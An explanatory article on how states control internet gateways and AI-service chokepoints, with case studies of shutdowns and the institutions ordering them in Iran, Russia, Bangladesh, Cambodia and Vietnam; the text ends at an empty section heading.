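# State control of chokepoints in the internet and in AI computing

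## What makes a place in a network or an AI service a chokepoint?

A chokepoint is a place that much traffic or supply must pass through, that few parties operate, and that is hard to go around. On the internet, the usual example is the small set of networks that carry a country's traffic across its border. Artificial intelligence (AI) services also have chokepoints, since large models need specialised chips in big data centres, and most people reach those models through the servers of a few companies. A government that controls a chokepoint can watch what passes through it, slow it, ration it or stop it. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, measured two such closures in one year, one from January 8 to 25 and the other for 86 days from March 1.

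The internet became more centralised as it grew, creating chokepoints that its early users did not expect. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) write that President Clinton, among others, thought the network almost impossible to control because its basic protocols reroute traffic when one route fails. They cite a figure that roughly 300 cables carry 97% of intercontinental traffic. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of these cables off Egypt and took down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia.

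### The path of a chat message

Suppose someone sends a chat message through a service whose servers are abroad. The phone has the service's name but needs its numerical address, which the Domain Name System (DNS) supplies. Phones normally query a DNS server that their internet provider runs. The provider can stop the message by returning a false address or none at all.

Once the phone has the address, it splits the message into packets and sends them to the provider's network. That network is an autonomous system (AS), a group of routers under one operator's routing policy. A university or a large company may run one too. *Borders and Gateways* (Leyba, Edwards and colleagues, 2019) puts the world total at over 60,000. No AS has a direct link to all the others, so each passes packets to a neighbour. They find routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), in which every AS announces to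 its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the announcement along. If an operator withdraws its announcements, other networks lose their route to those addresses.

Eventually the packets reach the international gateway, the equipment and links through which a country's networks exchange traffic with the rest of the world. *How Iran’s National Information Network Works* (2026) lists the stages in Iran's official design: an access network, an aggregation network that collects traffic from many access networks, a core network, border gateways, and finally the foreign internet. Operators can filter at the access network, in the core and at the border. After the border, the packets cross foreign networks, often by submarine cable, to the chat company's servers, where the company can drop the message or close the account.

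An operator's power over the traffic passing through its network depends partly on what it can read. Every packet carries its destination address in the open, so the crudest filter is a list of forbidden addresses. Deep packet inspection (DPI) also examines the contents or patterns of traffic to identify a service, which the operator can then block or throttle (deliberately slow down). Encryption scrambles the contents. Ordinary web encryption protects a message between the phone and the server, so the chat company can read it but the networks in between cannot. Under end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can unscramble the message, so the company cannot read it either. Neither kind fully hides which service the phone contacted, when, or how much data it sent, so a state can still stop a message it cannot read.

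### The path of a prompt

A prompt to a hosted AI model takes the same route to the company's servers as the chat message, so anything that can stop the message can also stop the prompt. The prompt is handled differently once it arrives.

A trained model consists of weights, the learned numbers that produce its answers. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute, the processing power of specialised chips, can run it. Developers use large amounts of compute to train a model, then copy the finished weights onto chips in data centres, which supply the electricity, cooling and fast connections the chips need. Model serving means running the trained model there and returning its answers to users. People usually reach the model through an app or website, while other software uses an API, an interface for sending requests to the model. Each API request normally carries a key that identifies the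 customer.

When a prompt arrives, the AI company's software checks the account or key, and the company can refuse the request because of who the customer is or which country it comes from. A filter may screen the text. The prompt then goes to a machine whose chips hold the model's weights, and the machine computes the answer. A second filter may screen the answer before it is sent back. The company can also close the account, and if it rents its data centre, the landlord can cut it off. A government can forbid a chip maker to supply the company or its landlord, which limits how many prompts the company can serve next year but doesn't affect the prompts it is serving now.

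Another difference, which matters for surveillance, is that a company that serves a model ordinarily has to process the prompt in readable form. Encryption therefore does not keep the prompt from the provider the way it can keep a chat message from the chat company.

### Three tests

A place on either of these two paths is a chokepoint only if it has few operators, much passes through it, and there is no easy way around it. Most places do not meet all three conditions.

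A café's router has one operator but carries almost no traffic. A big provider's DNS server handles many queries, but users can switch to another in a minute, so it isn't a chokepoint unless the state also blocks the alternatives. A national gateway run by one or two licensed firms meets all three tests. An AI model that only its developer serves has a single operator, and the way around it is to use another model, which may not be good enough. An open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, has as many possible operators as there are firms with enough chips to run it. Farrell and Newman make a similar point about trade in general, that commodities with many suppliers and no shared network infrastructure are unlikely to give any state this kind of leverage.

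States can also create chokepoints by blocking the alternatives. Leyba and colleagues give the example of China, where blocking Twitter and WhatsApp at the network level is a precondition for censorship inside the domestic services Weibo and WeChat. Filtering inside Weibo would matter much less if people could easily leave.

### Measuring national chokepoints

The simplest measure is the number of providers in a country that have a direct link to a foreign provider. James Cowie, of the network-monitoring firm Renesys, counted them for each country in 2012. In his post, which appears on Gizmodo as *Could an Internet Blackout Happen In Your Country?*, he treats the total as roughly the number of phone calls a government would need to make to disconnect the country.

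| Providers at the border | Cowie's risk of disconnection | Countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 2 | Severe | 61 |
| Fewer than 10 | Significant | 72 |
| More than 10, fewer than about 40 | Fairly low | 58 |
| More than 40 | Extremely resistant | about 32 |

A head count treats a giant and a minnow alike. Leyba and colleagues weighted operators by the routes that depend on them. They took every border AS, meaning one with a direct link to an AS registered in another country, and simulated the route that traffic would probably follow between each pair of ASes in the world, given what researchers have inferred about which networks pay which others for service. The chokepoint potential of a border AS, *a*, is then a fraction:

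cp(*a*) = routes across the country's border that include *a* ÷ all routes across that border

A country's national chokepoint potential is 1/*j*, where *j* is the smallest number of border ASes whose fractions add up to more than 90%. A higher score means that fewer operators control the border.

China was at one extreme in the 2018 data, with a single AS on over 80% of its international routes and two enough for more than 90%. In Brazil, the United States and Russia, the largest border AS had only around 10%. Over the preceding decade, China's score rose substantially, while those of Germany and Brazil fell. Cowie had placed China in his fairly low-risk group. Part of the gap may be real change between 2012 and 2018, but it also seems to reflect the weakness of counting providers, because China had more than ten border providers and most of them hardly mattered.

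Leyba and colleagues also found a statistically significant tendency for countries with higher scores to rank worse on Freedom House's ratings of internet freedom, though they do not claim to know the cause. There are exceptions. Estonia and Iceland are free but concentrated, probably because they have so few networks, and Russia is unfree but has a relatively open border. The score seems to measure how easy control would be, not whether a government wants it or has found a harder way to get it. It also counts routes without considering traffic volume, so a route to a small college counts as much as a route to a video platform.

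Gamero-Garrido, Carisimo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Nations' Exposure to Traffic Observation and Selective Tampering*, weighted by internet addresses instead. They studied 75 countries, with a total of about a billion users, whose networks mostly buy their foreign connections from larger carriers. An AS scores 0.5 if it directly serves half of a country's addresses, or if it serves all of them but only through one other network, because the formula divides by the number of steps. The top AS scored 0.96 in both Cuba and Libya, and under 0.2 in Turkey, Belarus and Bangladesh. In 34 of the 75 countries, one AS could observe traffic bound for over 40% of the addresses. Where the researchers could check their results with operators inside the country, their lists of the five most influential ASes were 90% accurate on average.

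### Two operators against forty

A hypothetical country has two gateway operators, one carrying 60% of the traffic and the other 40%. A state that wants to stop 90% of the traffic needs both to comply, because closing the larger one stops only 60%. If the split were 92 to 8, the state would need only the larger operator to comply.

In a country with forty operators of equal size, each carries 2.5%, so thirty-six must comply to stop 90% (thirty-seven under the formula above, which requires more than 90%). Real operators are rarely equal in size. If eight of the forty carry 12% each and the other thirty-two share the last 4%, those eight are enough, because together they carry 96%, while seven would carry 84%.

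The true number is likely to be somewhat higher, because this arithmetic treats traffic as staying where it was. When one operator closes, networks with a second supplier switch to it until the remaining links fill up.

Iran is close to the two-operator case. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka identify two primary international gateways, and domestic operators depend on the larger one, a state company. Between January 7 and 16, 2026, the number of machines visible from abroad fell by 98.7% at the state telecom company, 95.5% at commercial providers and 94.4% on mobile infrastructure. Different organisations run those networks, but their customers could lose international access without any of them acting.

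Having many operators protects a country from a shutdown only if some of them can refuse the government's orders. *A quarter of world's Internet users rely on infrastructure at high risk* (Patringenaru, 2022) reports that Bangladesh went from two providers to over thirty after the government opened the sector to private firms, and the country was among the least exposed in the 75-country study. Yet during the protests of 2024, its telecoms regulator told all gateway operators to halt broadband. The Financial Express' *Experts favour written orders to prevent future blackouts* says the regulator set up a WhatsApp group with the firms that run the international land cables, sent directives through it and threatened to punish anyone who disobeyed. The regulator could therefore reach these firms through one group chat instead of the separate phone calls Cowie described.

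### Weaponized interdependence

Cowie's count and the chokepoint score mainly concern a state's grip on its own population. The 75-country study also picked up outsiders: Gamero-Garrido and colleagues found that the international carriers Lumen, Telia and Cogent each ranked among the five most influential networks in 24 or 25 of the countries. Some states sit astride other people's traffic in this way, and a tight grip at home does not put a state among them. Karlin, Forrest and Rexford (2009), in *Nation-State Routing*, found that Iran and China had relatively little effect on routes between other countries, while the United States, Britain and Germany were central to them. Acharya, Chakravarty and Gosain, in *Few Throats to Choke* (2018), found that just 30 ASes sat on over 90% of the world's routes to popular websites. (Leyba and colleagues object that the list of websites leaned towards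 China, which may bias the result.)

Farrell and Newman call the use of such positions "weaponized interdependence". Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. The argument is that newcomers to a network tend to connect to whatever already has the most connections, so a few hubs end up as intermediaries for almost everyone. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, and the states with jurisdiction over the hubs gain leverage as a result.

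A state can use a hub in two ways. It can gather information from what flows through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or deny others the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. A state that can do one cannot necessarily do the other, because it also needs laws and agencies that let it compel the companies involved. Farrell and Newman mainly compare the internet with SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international transfers. The United States and its allies could both monitor SWIFT and cut others off from it. They judged in 2019 that the United States could oblige the internet's hub companies to hand over information but had no domestic institutions for demanding that those companies shut another state out.

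Farrell and Newman argue that established hubs are very hard to displace, because a challenger has to persuade many users to move at once, though they limit this claim to the short and medium term. They are responding to an older view, which they associate with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that dependence runs both ways and that lopsided networks even out as rivals fill the gaps. How long a hub lasts is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a cable, a payment system and a chip.

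### Four powers over a chokepoint

People often say that a state "controls" a gateway or a service, and the word covers at least four different powers.

A state owns a chokepoint when it, or a company it holds, runs the equipment. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues found that state-owned networks accounted for at least 90% of connectivity in Ethiopia, Cuba, Libya and Yemen, by their measure. They add that ownership shows a state has the opportunity to exert control, not that it intends to.

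A state can control a chokepoint by ordering its operator to do a particular thing, such as close a link or drop a customer. The state doesn't need to own the chokepoint, and sometimes it needs little legal authority. The Internet Society's *How to Fix the Legacy of Internet Shutdowns in Bangladesh* (2024) reports that an investigation under the country's interim government found that two agencies had issued the 2024 shutdown orders without judicial or administrative approval.

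Supervision is an ongoing relationship in which the state licenses the operator, sets its conditions, inspects it and can punish it. This power works slowly, but it determines how many operators exist, as it did when Bangladesh opened its market. It also explains why a private firm that needs to keep its licence may heed an order sent by WhatsApp.

The panopticon effect, applied here to any chokepoint, domestic or foreign, is the ability to see what passes through it. A security service may be able to tap a gateway without having the authority to close it, while a regulator with that authority may be unable to read the traffic. An observer of an encrypted chat may learn little more than who contacted which service and when, but an observer with access to prompts on a company's servers can sometimes read the full text of the questions and answers.

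## Who commands a country's internet gateway?

A government that wants to close a gateway needs somebody whose orders the engineers will follow. In Bangladesh in 2024 that was a telecoms regulator. Elsewhere it may be the minister in charge of a state company, a council of officials, an intelligence service or the army. Who holds this authority affects who can object beforehand and whether a court can examine the order afterwards.

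Five arrangements are common, and most governments combine several of them.

| Arrangement | Who orders | Who executes | Who can refuse | Who reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State ownership | The minister or board in charge of the company | The company's engineers | Managers, at the risk of their jobs | Usually the government itself |
| Licence condition | The regulator | A private operator | The operator, at the risk of a fine or its licence | A court, if the operator can appeal |
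| Statutory order | The agency that the law names | Every operator the law covers | Nobody, outside the law's own exceptions | A court, if it can see the order and its grounds |
| Supervisory commission | A committee of agencies | A ministry or an operator | Member agencies, by voting against | Whoever created the commission |
| Placement under security forces | Commanders or a security ministry | Officers, or a company they own | Hardly anyone | Seldom a civilian court |

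A government can close a gateway most directly when a state company runs it, because the minister who wants it closed already controls the firm. With private operators, the government can use the licence. In Russia, the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, can fine operators or suspend their licences, according to Morgan Lewis' *Telecoms and Media in Russia* (2020). An operator can refuse an instruction and contest the penalty, but it risks its business in the meantime. A statutory order is harder to refuse, since refusal breaks the law.

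Commissions make it harder to tell who is responsible for a closure. In Iran, for example, several agencies vote and a ministry carries out the result, so outsiders may never learn which agency pushed for the closure.

### Iran's councils and its gateway company

The Supreme National Security Council (SNSC) gives the orders to cut and restore internet access in Iran. The president chairs it, and under Article 176 of the constitution its decisions take effect once the Supreme Leader confirms them. According to AFP's *Iran judiciary suspends presidential body after it ordered internet restored* (2026), the council has the ultimate authority to restore the internet.

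The Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, a state company under the communications ministry, runs Iran's main international gateway and carries out the orders. The Cypriot news site SigmaLive, citing Iran's Fars News Agency, reported that the Supreme National Security Council (SNSC) decided in January 2026 to end that month's shutdown and sent its decision to the ministry. The company's chief executive told journalists when he expected the connection to stabilize.

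The Supreme Council of Cyberspace is a separate body, set up in 2012 under the Supreme Leader's oversight. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression organisation, calls it Iran's central internet policy body and argues that its power has been growing. The council has no authority to turn the internet on or off, according to ASL19's *Who Controls Iran's Internet?* (2026), but its rules can determine who stays connected. Filterwatch's *The Fragmented Return* (2026) traces Iran's tiered internet, which gives different classes of user different levels of access, to a regulation the council approved in July 2025. The Supreme National Security Council (SNSC) later approved the business version, "Internet Pro", according to a government spokesperson cited in The Times of Israel's *Iran eases internet curbs for businesses as blackout enters third month*.

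The role of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force alongside Iran's regular army, is harder to establish. The Guard has a documented seat on a regulatory commission under the Supreme Council of Cyberspace. Beyond that, the evidence is mostly reports of influence. Annahar's *Inside Iran’s digital blackout* (2026) cites unspecified "internal information" that the Guard had a prominent part in the decisions to cut access. The Daily Herald reported during the wartime blackout that the security services, notably the Guard, were overruling the civilian government's pleas to reconnect.

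The claim is plausible. President Masoud Pezeshkian chairs the council that imposed the blackout, and a journalist close to him told Annahar that he opposed it. But influence over a council is different from legal power to command the gateway company. Filterwatch attributes the shutdown order of February 27 to a faction working through the SNSC, particularly its secretariat.

### The dispute over reopening

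On May 12, 2026, Pezeshkian tried to move the decision to a new task force on cyberspace under his first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref. Its powers included deciding when to restrict the internet. Eleven of its fifteen members met on May 25 and voted nine to two to reconnect, according to the communications minister. Iran International's *Pezeshkian tells Qatar Iran ready for ar-ending framework* also relays a report of three votes against. One of the strongest opponents was reportedly the secretary of the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, whom Pezeshkian had kept in the post.

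The next day the Administrative Justice Court suspended the document that established the task force. ASL19 reports that news outlets identified the complainants as four members of the Supreme Council of Cyberspace. The court said it had taken no position on whether Iran should be connected. It considered the task force illegal, so none of its decisions could have legal force.

According to ASL19, the court's power to do this depended on whether the task force belonged to the ordinary government or to the SNSC. If it belonged to the government, the court could strike it down for intruding on an institution of the Supreme Leader. The Supreme Court had set a precedent in 2020, when it held that the government could not change the structure of the National Cyberspace Center because the Leader had founded it by direct order. If the task force belonged to the SNSC, the court had no power over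 it. Iran Daily's *Gov’t moves to restore Internet access after wartime blackout* reports that Aref claimed it belonged to both, because Pezeshkian had signed as president and as chairman of the SNSC. Fars, which has ties to the Guard, initially argued that only the SNSC could lift restrictions it had imposed, but softened its position within hours.

If ASL19 is right about the court's jurisdiction, the court could not review the order to close the internet, but it could hear a challenge to the order to reopen it because a new body of uncertain status had issued that order. ASL19 also concludes that such a rapid suspension is highly unusual, based on 1,302 of the court's rulings from 2013 to 2026 that the fact-checking group Factnameh reviewed. The court normally reserves suspensions for irreversible acts, such as demolishing a building.

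The ministry went ahead anyway, relying on the president's written order. By the early hours of May 29, connectivity was returning but was unstable. At least for those few days, the ministry's willingness to carry out the president's order mattered more than the court's ruling.

### The "User Protection" bill

Iran's parliament has argued since 2018 over a bill that would set out in law who controls the country's internet gateways. The first version, a bill on messaging apps, put the General Staff of the Armed Forces in charge of the country's "digital borders", including data passing through international gateways. Filterwatch noted in 2020 that this would have taken the job away from the communications ministry and the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. In late 2019, parliament's research centre proposed a softer version that would give the Supreme National Security Council three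 months to choose which body or bodies would be responsible. A later draft gave the armed forces a direct role again. According to Kayhan Life, Article 5 of that draft required them to prevent the unauthorised flow of data across the border, with the Supreme Leader approving their recommendations.

The draft of July 2021, by then widely known as the User Protection bill, chose a committee. Article 9 created a task force that would "manage the country’s internal and external traffic through secure border gateways", in the translation of the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Total Control Over Internet Use in Iran Sought by Security Agencies*. The head of the National Cyberspace Center would chair it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2022), a joint statement with other rights groups, lists the seven bodies that would have had representatives in a later draft:

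- the General Staff of the Armed Forces
- the Revolutionary Guard's intelligence organisation
- the Ministry of Intelligence
- the Passive Defense Organization
- the police
- the prosecutor general's office
- the communications ministry

The Iran Primer's *New "Protection" Bill on Internet Freedom* describes the bill as essentially putting the gateways under the control of the armed forces. That description fits the 2018 text better than the later one, which shared control among military, police, intelligence and civilian bodies. The practical difference may have been small, since the communications ministry would have had one of seven seats.

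The bill would also require foreign platforms to appoint a representative in Iran, store important data about Iranian users there and cooperate with surveillance and censorship. The state would throttle those that refused and could eventually ban them. ARTICLE 19 reported that a Supreme Regulatory Commission would also cap the share of bandwidth available to international services. Even a legal foreign video service could therefore become too slow to use.

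The licensing of messaging services came from the older drafts. The 2019 review proposed a committee with power to license messaging apps, fine them and manage a fund to support them. Only Iranians would be able to own or invest in a domestic app, because the review dropped an earlier provision letting foreign investors hold up to 49%. A foreign app would need an Iranian company to represent it and carry its legal liability. The first draft would have required a licence to create or run a group chat. The review instead required groups and channels with at least 5,000 members to register.

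None of these drafts became law. In July 2021 parliament voted to use Article 85 of the constitution, which lets a small committee pass a law for a trial period, in this case three to five years. The committee approved the bill's central elements on February 22, 2022. A parliamentary official annulled the vote for breaking procedure, and within a day 150 members had asked for a debate in the full chamber. Filterwatch's *Regulatory Framework for Online Services (“User Protection” Bill)* still lists the bill as pending. It names Pezeshkian among the bill's opponents and Reza Taghipour, one of the four men who went to court in 2026, among its supporters.

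The Supreme Council of Cyberspace put part of the bill into effect without parliament's approval. In a directive of September 6, 2022, it appointed twelve members to the Supreme Regulatory Commission, including representatives of the Revolutionary Guard, the police, the Intelligence Ministry and the judiciary, as Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty reported in *Iran Accused Of Secretly Implementing Controversial Draft Internet Bill*. ARTICLE 19's *Iran* notes that three of the bill's 22 articles concerned this commission and objects that such proposals lacked enough support to pass parliament. The council also introduced its 2025 regulation on tiered access without a parliamentary vote.

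The SNSC was already closing the internet without the gateway task force, so the task force matters less than it may seem. Filterwatch attributes the November 2019 shutdown to the same council. The bill would mainly have added a standing body to manage traffic day to day, backed by prison terms of up to ten years for internet providers that let unlicensed foreign services reach Iranian users' data. In September 2026 Radio Farda reported a new draft on "organising cyberspace" that observers regard as the old bill under another name.

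### Russia's legal powers

Russia has many more gateway operators than Iran, so its government has relied on laws that bind all of them. The 2019 "sovereign internet" law provided for central management of the public network, using filtering equipment (TSPU) inside operators' networks. This regime is in Article 65.1 of the Communications Law, which Pleshanova, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in a legal chronicle for *Zakon*, identify as the basis for the government's new rules, Decree No. 1667 of October 27, 2025.

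The decree took effect on March 1, 2026, and runs until March 1, 2032. It lets Roskomnadzor change traffic routes, filter traffic, block external channels and isolate the Russian internet from the rest of the world, according to www1.ru's *Manually* (2025). The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Directive Expands Internet Control* says that the decision lies with a committee of the digital ministry, Roskomnadzor and the Federal Security Service (FSB), the main domestic security agency. In Realnoe Vremya's *Russia tightens control over the internet*, Roskomnadzor executes and the other two coordinate, which also gives the FSB a formal role.

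According to a summary of the decree by the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, operators must follow instructions and notify Roskomnadzor if they cannot. They may route traffic around the state's filtering equipment only when it malfunctions and certain conditions are met.

A second law lets the FSB go directly to the operators. The FSB could already restrict communications during a declared counterterrorism operation. That regime has applied in the border regions of Belgorod, Bryansk and Kursk since August 2024, and it applied in Moscow for several days during the 2023 mutiny led by the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. Meduza's *Russia is set to grant the FSB total control over communications shutdowns* (2026) describes the bill as an attempt to formalise an existing practice.

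Russia's lower house passed the bill giving the FSB authority to shut down the internet on February 17, 2026, by 393 votes to 13, and President Vladimir Putin signed it on February 20. The Moscow Times' *State Duma Passes Bill Giving FSB Authority to Shut Down Internet* (2026) reports that before the bill passed, legislators changed the FSB's "requests" to binding "requirements" and removed "security threats" as the justification. The president now sets the cases in which the FSB may act. According to the journalist Farida Rustamova, he had already done so in a secret decree in August 2025.

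The law also protects operators from liability to subscribers for interruptions that result from obeying the FSB, according to Business Magazine's *Russia passes law obliging telecom operators to cut off communications* (2026). Without the fear of paying damages, operators have one less reason to resist. Judges also lose one way to examine a shutdown, because a customer who sues the phone company no longer has a case. Suing the FSB would be harder, especially if its authority comes from a decree the customer cannot read.

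### The FSB's internal division of roles

Several FSB departments have dealt with the internet, though the law names the FSB as a single body. *Who Is Responsible for the Demise of the Russian Internet?* (2026), by Maria Kolomychenko for the Carnegie Endowment's Russia centre, describes the older arrangement. The Information Security Center, part of the FSB's counterintelligence arm (the First Service), set the main approach to regulation and assigned officers to watch over the digital ministry and large technology companies. The Scientific and Technical Service (the Third Service) handled practical control.

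The independent business outlet The Bell reported in April 2026 that the FSB's Second Service had taken control of Russia's internet. The branch handles counterterrorism and the protection of the constitutional order, and it also pursues political opponents. Meduza's *FSB unit linked to Navalny poisoning now controls Russia’s internet* relays the account. One industry source said that the Second Service was behind the restrictions on WhatsApp and Telegram calls in August 2025. Another said that its chief, Alexei Sedov, promised Putin around that time to "bring order to the internet" and was given full freedom to do so.

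All of these sources are anonymous, and the account of the meeting with Putin seems to come from only one of them. The evidence for the Second Service's presence in the industry is somewhat better. An industry source said Second Service officers attended a digital ministry meeting in late March 2026, where company heads had to sign orders to fight circumvention tools and hand the papers straight back. A telecoms employee separately confirmed to The Bell that the Second Service was now giving the orders. Kolomychenko gives much the same account in her essay, but she is a special correspondent for The Bell, so it isn't independent confirmation.

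Kolomychenko is more specific about Moscow, which lost mobile internet for nearly three weeks in March. She writes that officers of the Third Service gave the order to the operators, but industry representatives say the officers hinted that they were following orders from above. It is not known whose orders these were, but they could have come from the Second Service, the FSB's leadership or the Kremlin. An operator doesn't need to know, because the law obliges it to obey the FSB whichever department calls.

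### Cambodia and Vietnam

Cambodia planned to create a chokepoint by decree. A sub-decree of February 2021 required all operators to send their international traffic through a National Internet Gateway, whose own operators the government would appoint. These appointed operators were to help the authorities cut connections that harmed state revenue, security, social order or national culture. The government postponed the switch in February 2022, shortly before the deadline.

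In Vietnam, security ministries own some of the operators. The defence ministry owns Viettel, the largest, and in 2025 the government transferred MobiFone, another big mobile operator, to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Both are commercial companies, but each ministry could, as owner, order its company to close a link.

### Drones, cyberattacks and war

Governments usually justify these powers by pointing to an emergency. Russian officials cite Ukrainian drone attacks, which makes some sense for mobile data, because a drone can use a phone network to navigate or send back video. But deputy communications minister Igor Lebedev said the FSB law would also let security officials block ordinary calls, text messages and the post. Meduza's *Russia’s parliament passes law allowing FSB to order communications blocked* (2026) points out that the FSB can order a shutdown without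 alleging a security threat, because legislators removed the reference to such threats from the text.

The decree on central management also covers more than its stated purpose. The government presents it as a way to keep the network stable and secure, but its definition of a security threat includes spreading information that Russian law restricts and helping people get around the restrictions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Government adopted Decree No. 1667 on approval of Rules for centralised management*. Sharing a banned article therefore counts as a threat even if every cable and router is working normally. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, argues that the Kremlin's likely aim is to suppress discontent over the sacrifices that the war demands. The think tank is inferring the motive, but the decree's wording would allow such use.

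Iran's government also defends internet restrictions outside wartime. A Foreign Ministry document defends those of January 2026 as a response to unrest and "digital terrorism", intended partly to prevent violence from escalating. Iran International reports that Fars justified the wartime blackout by citing cyber-espionage and the need to protect critical infrastructure from an unprecedented wave of cyberattacks. Iran was at war with two states that have strong cyber capabilities, so the danger was presumably real.

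The blackout fits that reason only in part. Annahar noted on the 54th day of the blackout that it had continued after a ceasefire. Meanwhile, the state allowed selected users back online through Internet Pro. Filterwatch found that the offers spread beyond businesses, and that ordinary citizens received text messages inviting them to activate the service. Selling it to the public weakens a defence the state could make, that a limited number of known users is easier to monitor than a whole population. Aref himself compared the shutdown to closing an entire highway because of one bad driver.

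Secrecy makes the Russian limits harder to test. If Rustamova is right, the rules on when the FSB may cut service are in an unpublished decree, and they may be narrower than the law. Lebedev has said that some of the bill's language was deliberately vague to "confuse enemies". That vagueness also leaves Russian subscribers unable to tell whether a particular shutdown was lawful.

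## How is a national gateway closed or opened only to some?

Engineers at a national gateway can carry out an order to close it in several ways. They can withdraw the country's routes, keep the routes up but discard the traffic, reduce capacity until little works, or let through only the users and services on a whitelist. Their choice affects how easily outsiders can detect the closure and how much keeps working inside the country. Iran has used all of these methods since 2019.

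| Method | What engineers change | What outsiders can measure | What can keep working at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawing routes | BGP announcements | Routes vanish and traffic stops | Services that need nothing from abroad |
| Discarding traffic | Rules in the gateway's routers | Routes stay, but test packets get no answer | The same, plus any exceptions the state makes |
| Shrinking capacity | Speed and quality of border links | Routes stay and many machines answer, but traffic is low | Domestic services, and foreign ones badly |
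| Whitelisting | A general block with exceptions | Routes stay, and a little traffic comes from a few networks | Domestic services for most people, foreign ones for some |

### Withdrawing routes

When the gateway operator withdraws its BGP announcements, neighbouring networks delete the routes and pass on the withdrawal, until routers everywhere have no route to the country's addresses. A request from inside the country may still get out, but the reply cannot get back.

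Egypt closed its national gateway in January 2011, during the protests against President Hosni Mubarak. Its providers withdrew most of the country's routes, and the withdrawals were visible in public routing tables. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka cite an early study by Dainotti and colleagues, who analysed the shutdown using BGP data and stray traffic sent to unused addresses.

Withdrawing route announcements is imprecise as well as conspicuous. Each announcement covers a block of addresses, so an operator that wants to keep one bank online has to keep announcing the whole block that contains the bank's addresses. Iran relied only partly on withdrawal in its November 2019 shutdown, and the state gateway company also discarded traffic. Before the shutdown, the global routing table contained 85.1% of the address blocks allocated to Iran, which normally holds some back for domestic use or in reserve.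 At the lowest point, the table contained 54.7%, a loss of about 440 blocks.

### Discarding traffic

Routers learn routes from their neighbours and separately forward packets along them. Engineers can leave the routes in place and instruct the gateway's routers to discard packets, an instruction called a null route. Networks abroad keep sending packets because the route still appears to work. The gateway drops them without returning an error, so the destination appears to be offline.

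Iran seems to have moved to this method after 2019. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that between 80% and 88% of its address blocks stayed in the global routing table during the shutdowns of 2022 and 2026. A monitor that relied on BGP alone would therefore have shown the country as connected throughout.

Discarding traffic also lets a state make exceptions, because engineers can lift the rule for one address and keep it for neighbouring ones. They can also reopen the gateway without waiting for routes to spread around the world again.

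### Shrinking capacity

Operators can restrict a gateway without closing it by cutting its bandwidth or adding delay. Pages then load only partly and calls fail, and users can't easily tell whether the state, the provider or the website is at fault.

Starting on December 29, 2025, ten days before the national shutdown, Iranians in Tehran and several provincial cities reported that their phones appeared connected but apps would not load. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) found a possible sign of this in data from Cloudflare, an American company that delivers content for many websites. The Iranian traffic that Cloudflare classified as human fell to about 35% of its reference maximum by January 4, while the share from bots rose. The paper attributes this to people giving up on a bad connection while automated programs keep trying. A national holiday on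 January 2 may account for some of the early drop.

### Letting only a list through

A gateway usually allows traffic by default, but one with a whitelist drops everything except approved traffic. The list can include services, such as a search engine that everybody may use, or users whose lines the state exempts from the block.

Iran partly closed its gateway during its twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025. According to Aceto and colleagues, the gateway returned false DNS answers, allowed only certain protocols and used deep packet inspection to find and block the rest. International traffic fell by about 90%, but selected access continued.

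### What the monitors measure

Outsiders can't inspect Iran's gateway, so they infer its state from several signals. Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA), a project at Georgia Tech, uses three. It tracks BGP routes. It also uses active probing, which means sending test packets to 4.2 million blocks of addresses around the world at least once every ten minutes and recording which blocks answer. Finally, it monitors a "telescope", a range of unused addresses that receives stray traffic from scanning and attacks. If stray traffic from a country stops, its machines probably can't send traffic abroad.

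Kentik, an American network-analysis company, measures traffic volume from records that routers export, so it can tell when a country is still connected but carrying almost no traffic. Filterwatch mostly gathers reports from people inside Iran and reads them alongside other organisations' data. Those reports can reveal a cut in one district that would barely show on a national graph. None of the measurements from outside Iran shows how well its domestic network is working.

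Counting machines is another option, but it gave badly wrong results in Iran. Censys, which scans the whole internet every day, normally finds about 935,000 Iranian machines. After each of the two reopenings in 2026, the count rose to around 3.3 million and stayed there. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the increase to equipment at Iran's gateway that sent empty replies on behalf of other addresses, including some that cannot belong to any machine. Turkey, their comparison country, had no such jump. The same false replies made Iran appear to recover in April and May, when the count rose from 11,000 to 73,000. The share of address blocks that really answered stayed at about 2% during that time.

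### January 2026

Iran's January shutdown used more than one method. At 11:42 UTC on January 8, the gateway company began withdrawing its routes for IPv6, the newer address system, which carried less than 1% of traffic into Iran. Ordinary traffic started to fall at 16:30 and had almost stopped by 18:45. The company then disconnected from several foreign carriers, including Russia's Rostelecom. About 98% of Iran's address space in the older system, IPv4, stayed in the routing tables, according to Aceto and colleagues, but the share of networks responding to IODA's probes fell to about 3%.

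In the first phase, the authorities also cut the domestic network, landlines and even privileged SIM cards. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) calls this a rushed, "blunt force" reaction. Some approved users kept posting abroad during those ten days, so privileged access can't have stayed off for everyone.

A little traffic returned on January 18 but soon vanished. Traffic recovered more strongly on January 26, though at first only to about 25% of its earlier level, and a whitelist limited which services people could reach. Google Search, Gmail, the main app stores, ChatGPT and GitHub worked, while Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X required circumvention tools. Tests by OONI, a project whose volunteers run measurement software on their own devices, showed that WhatsApp, which had generally worked before January, was completely blocked.

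### The wartime shutdown

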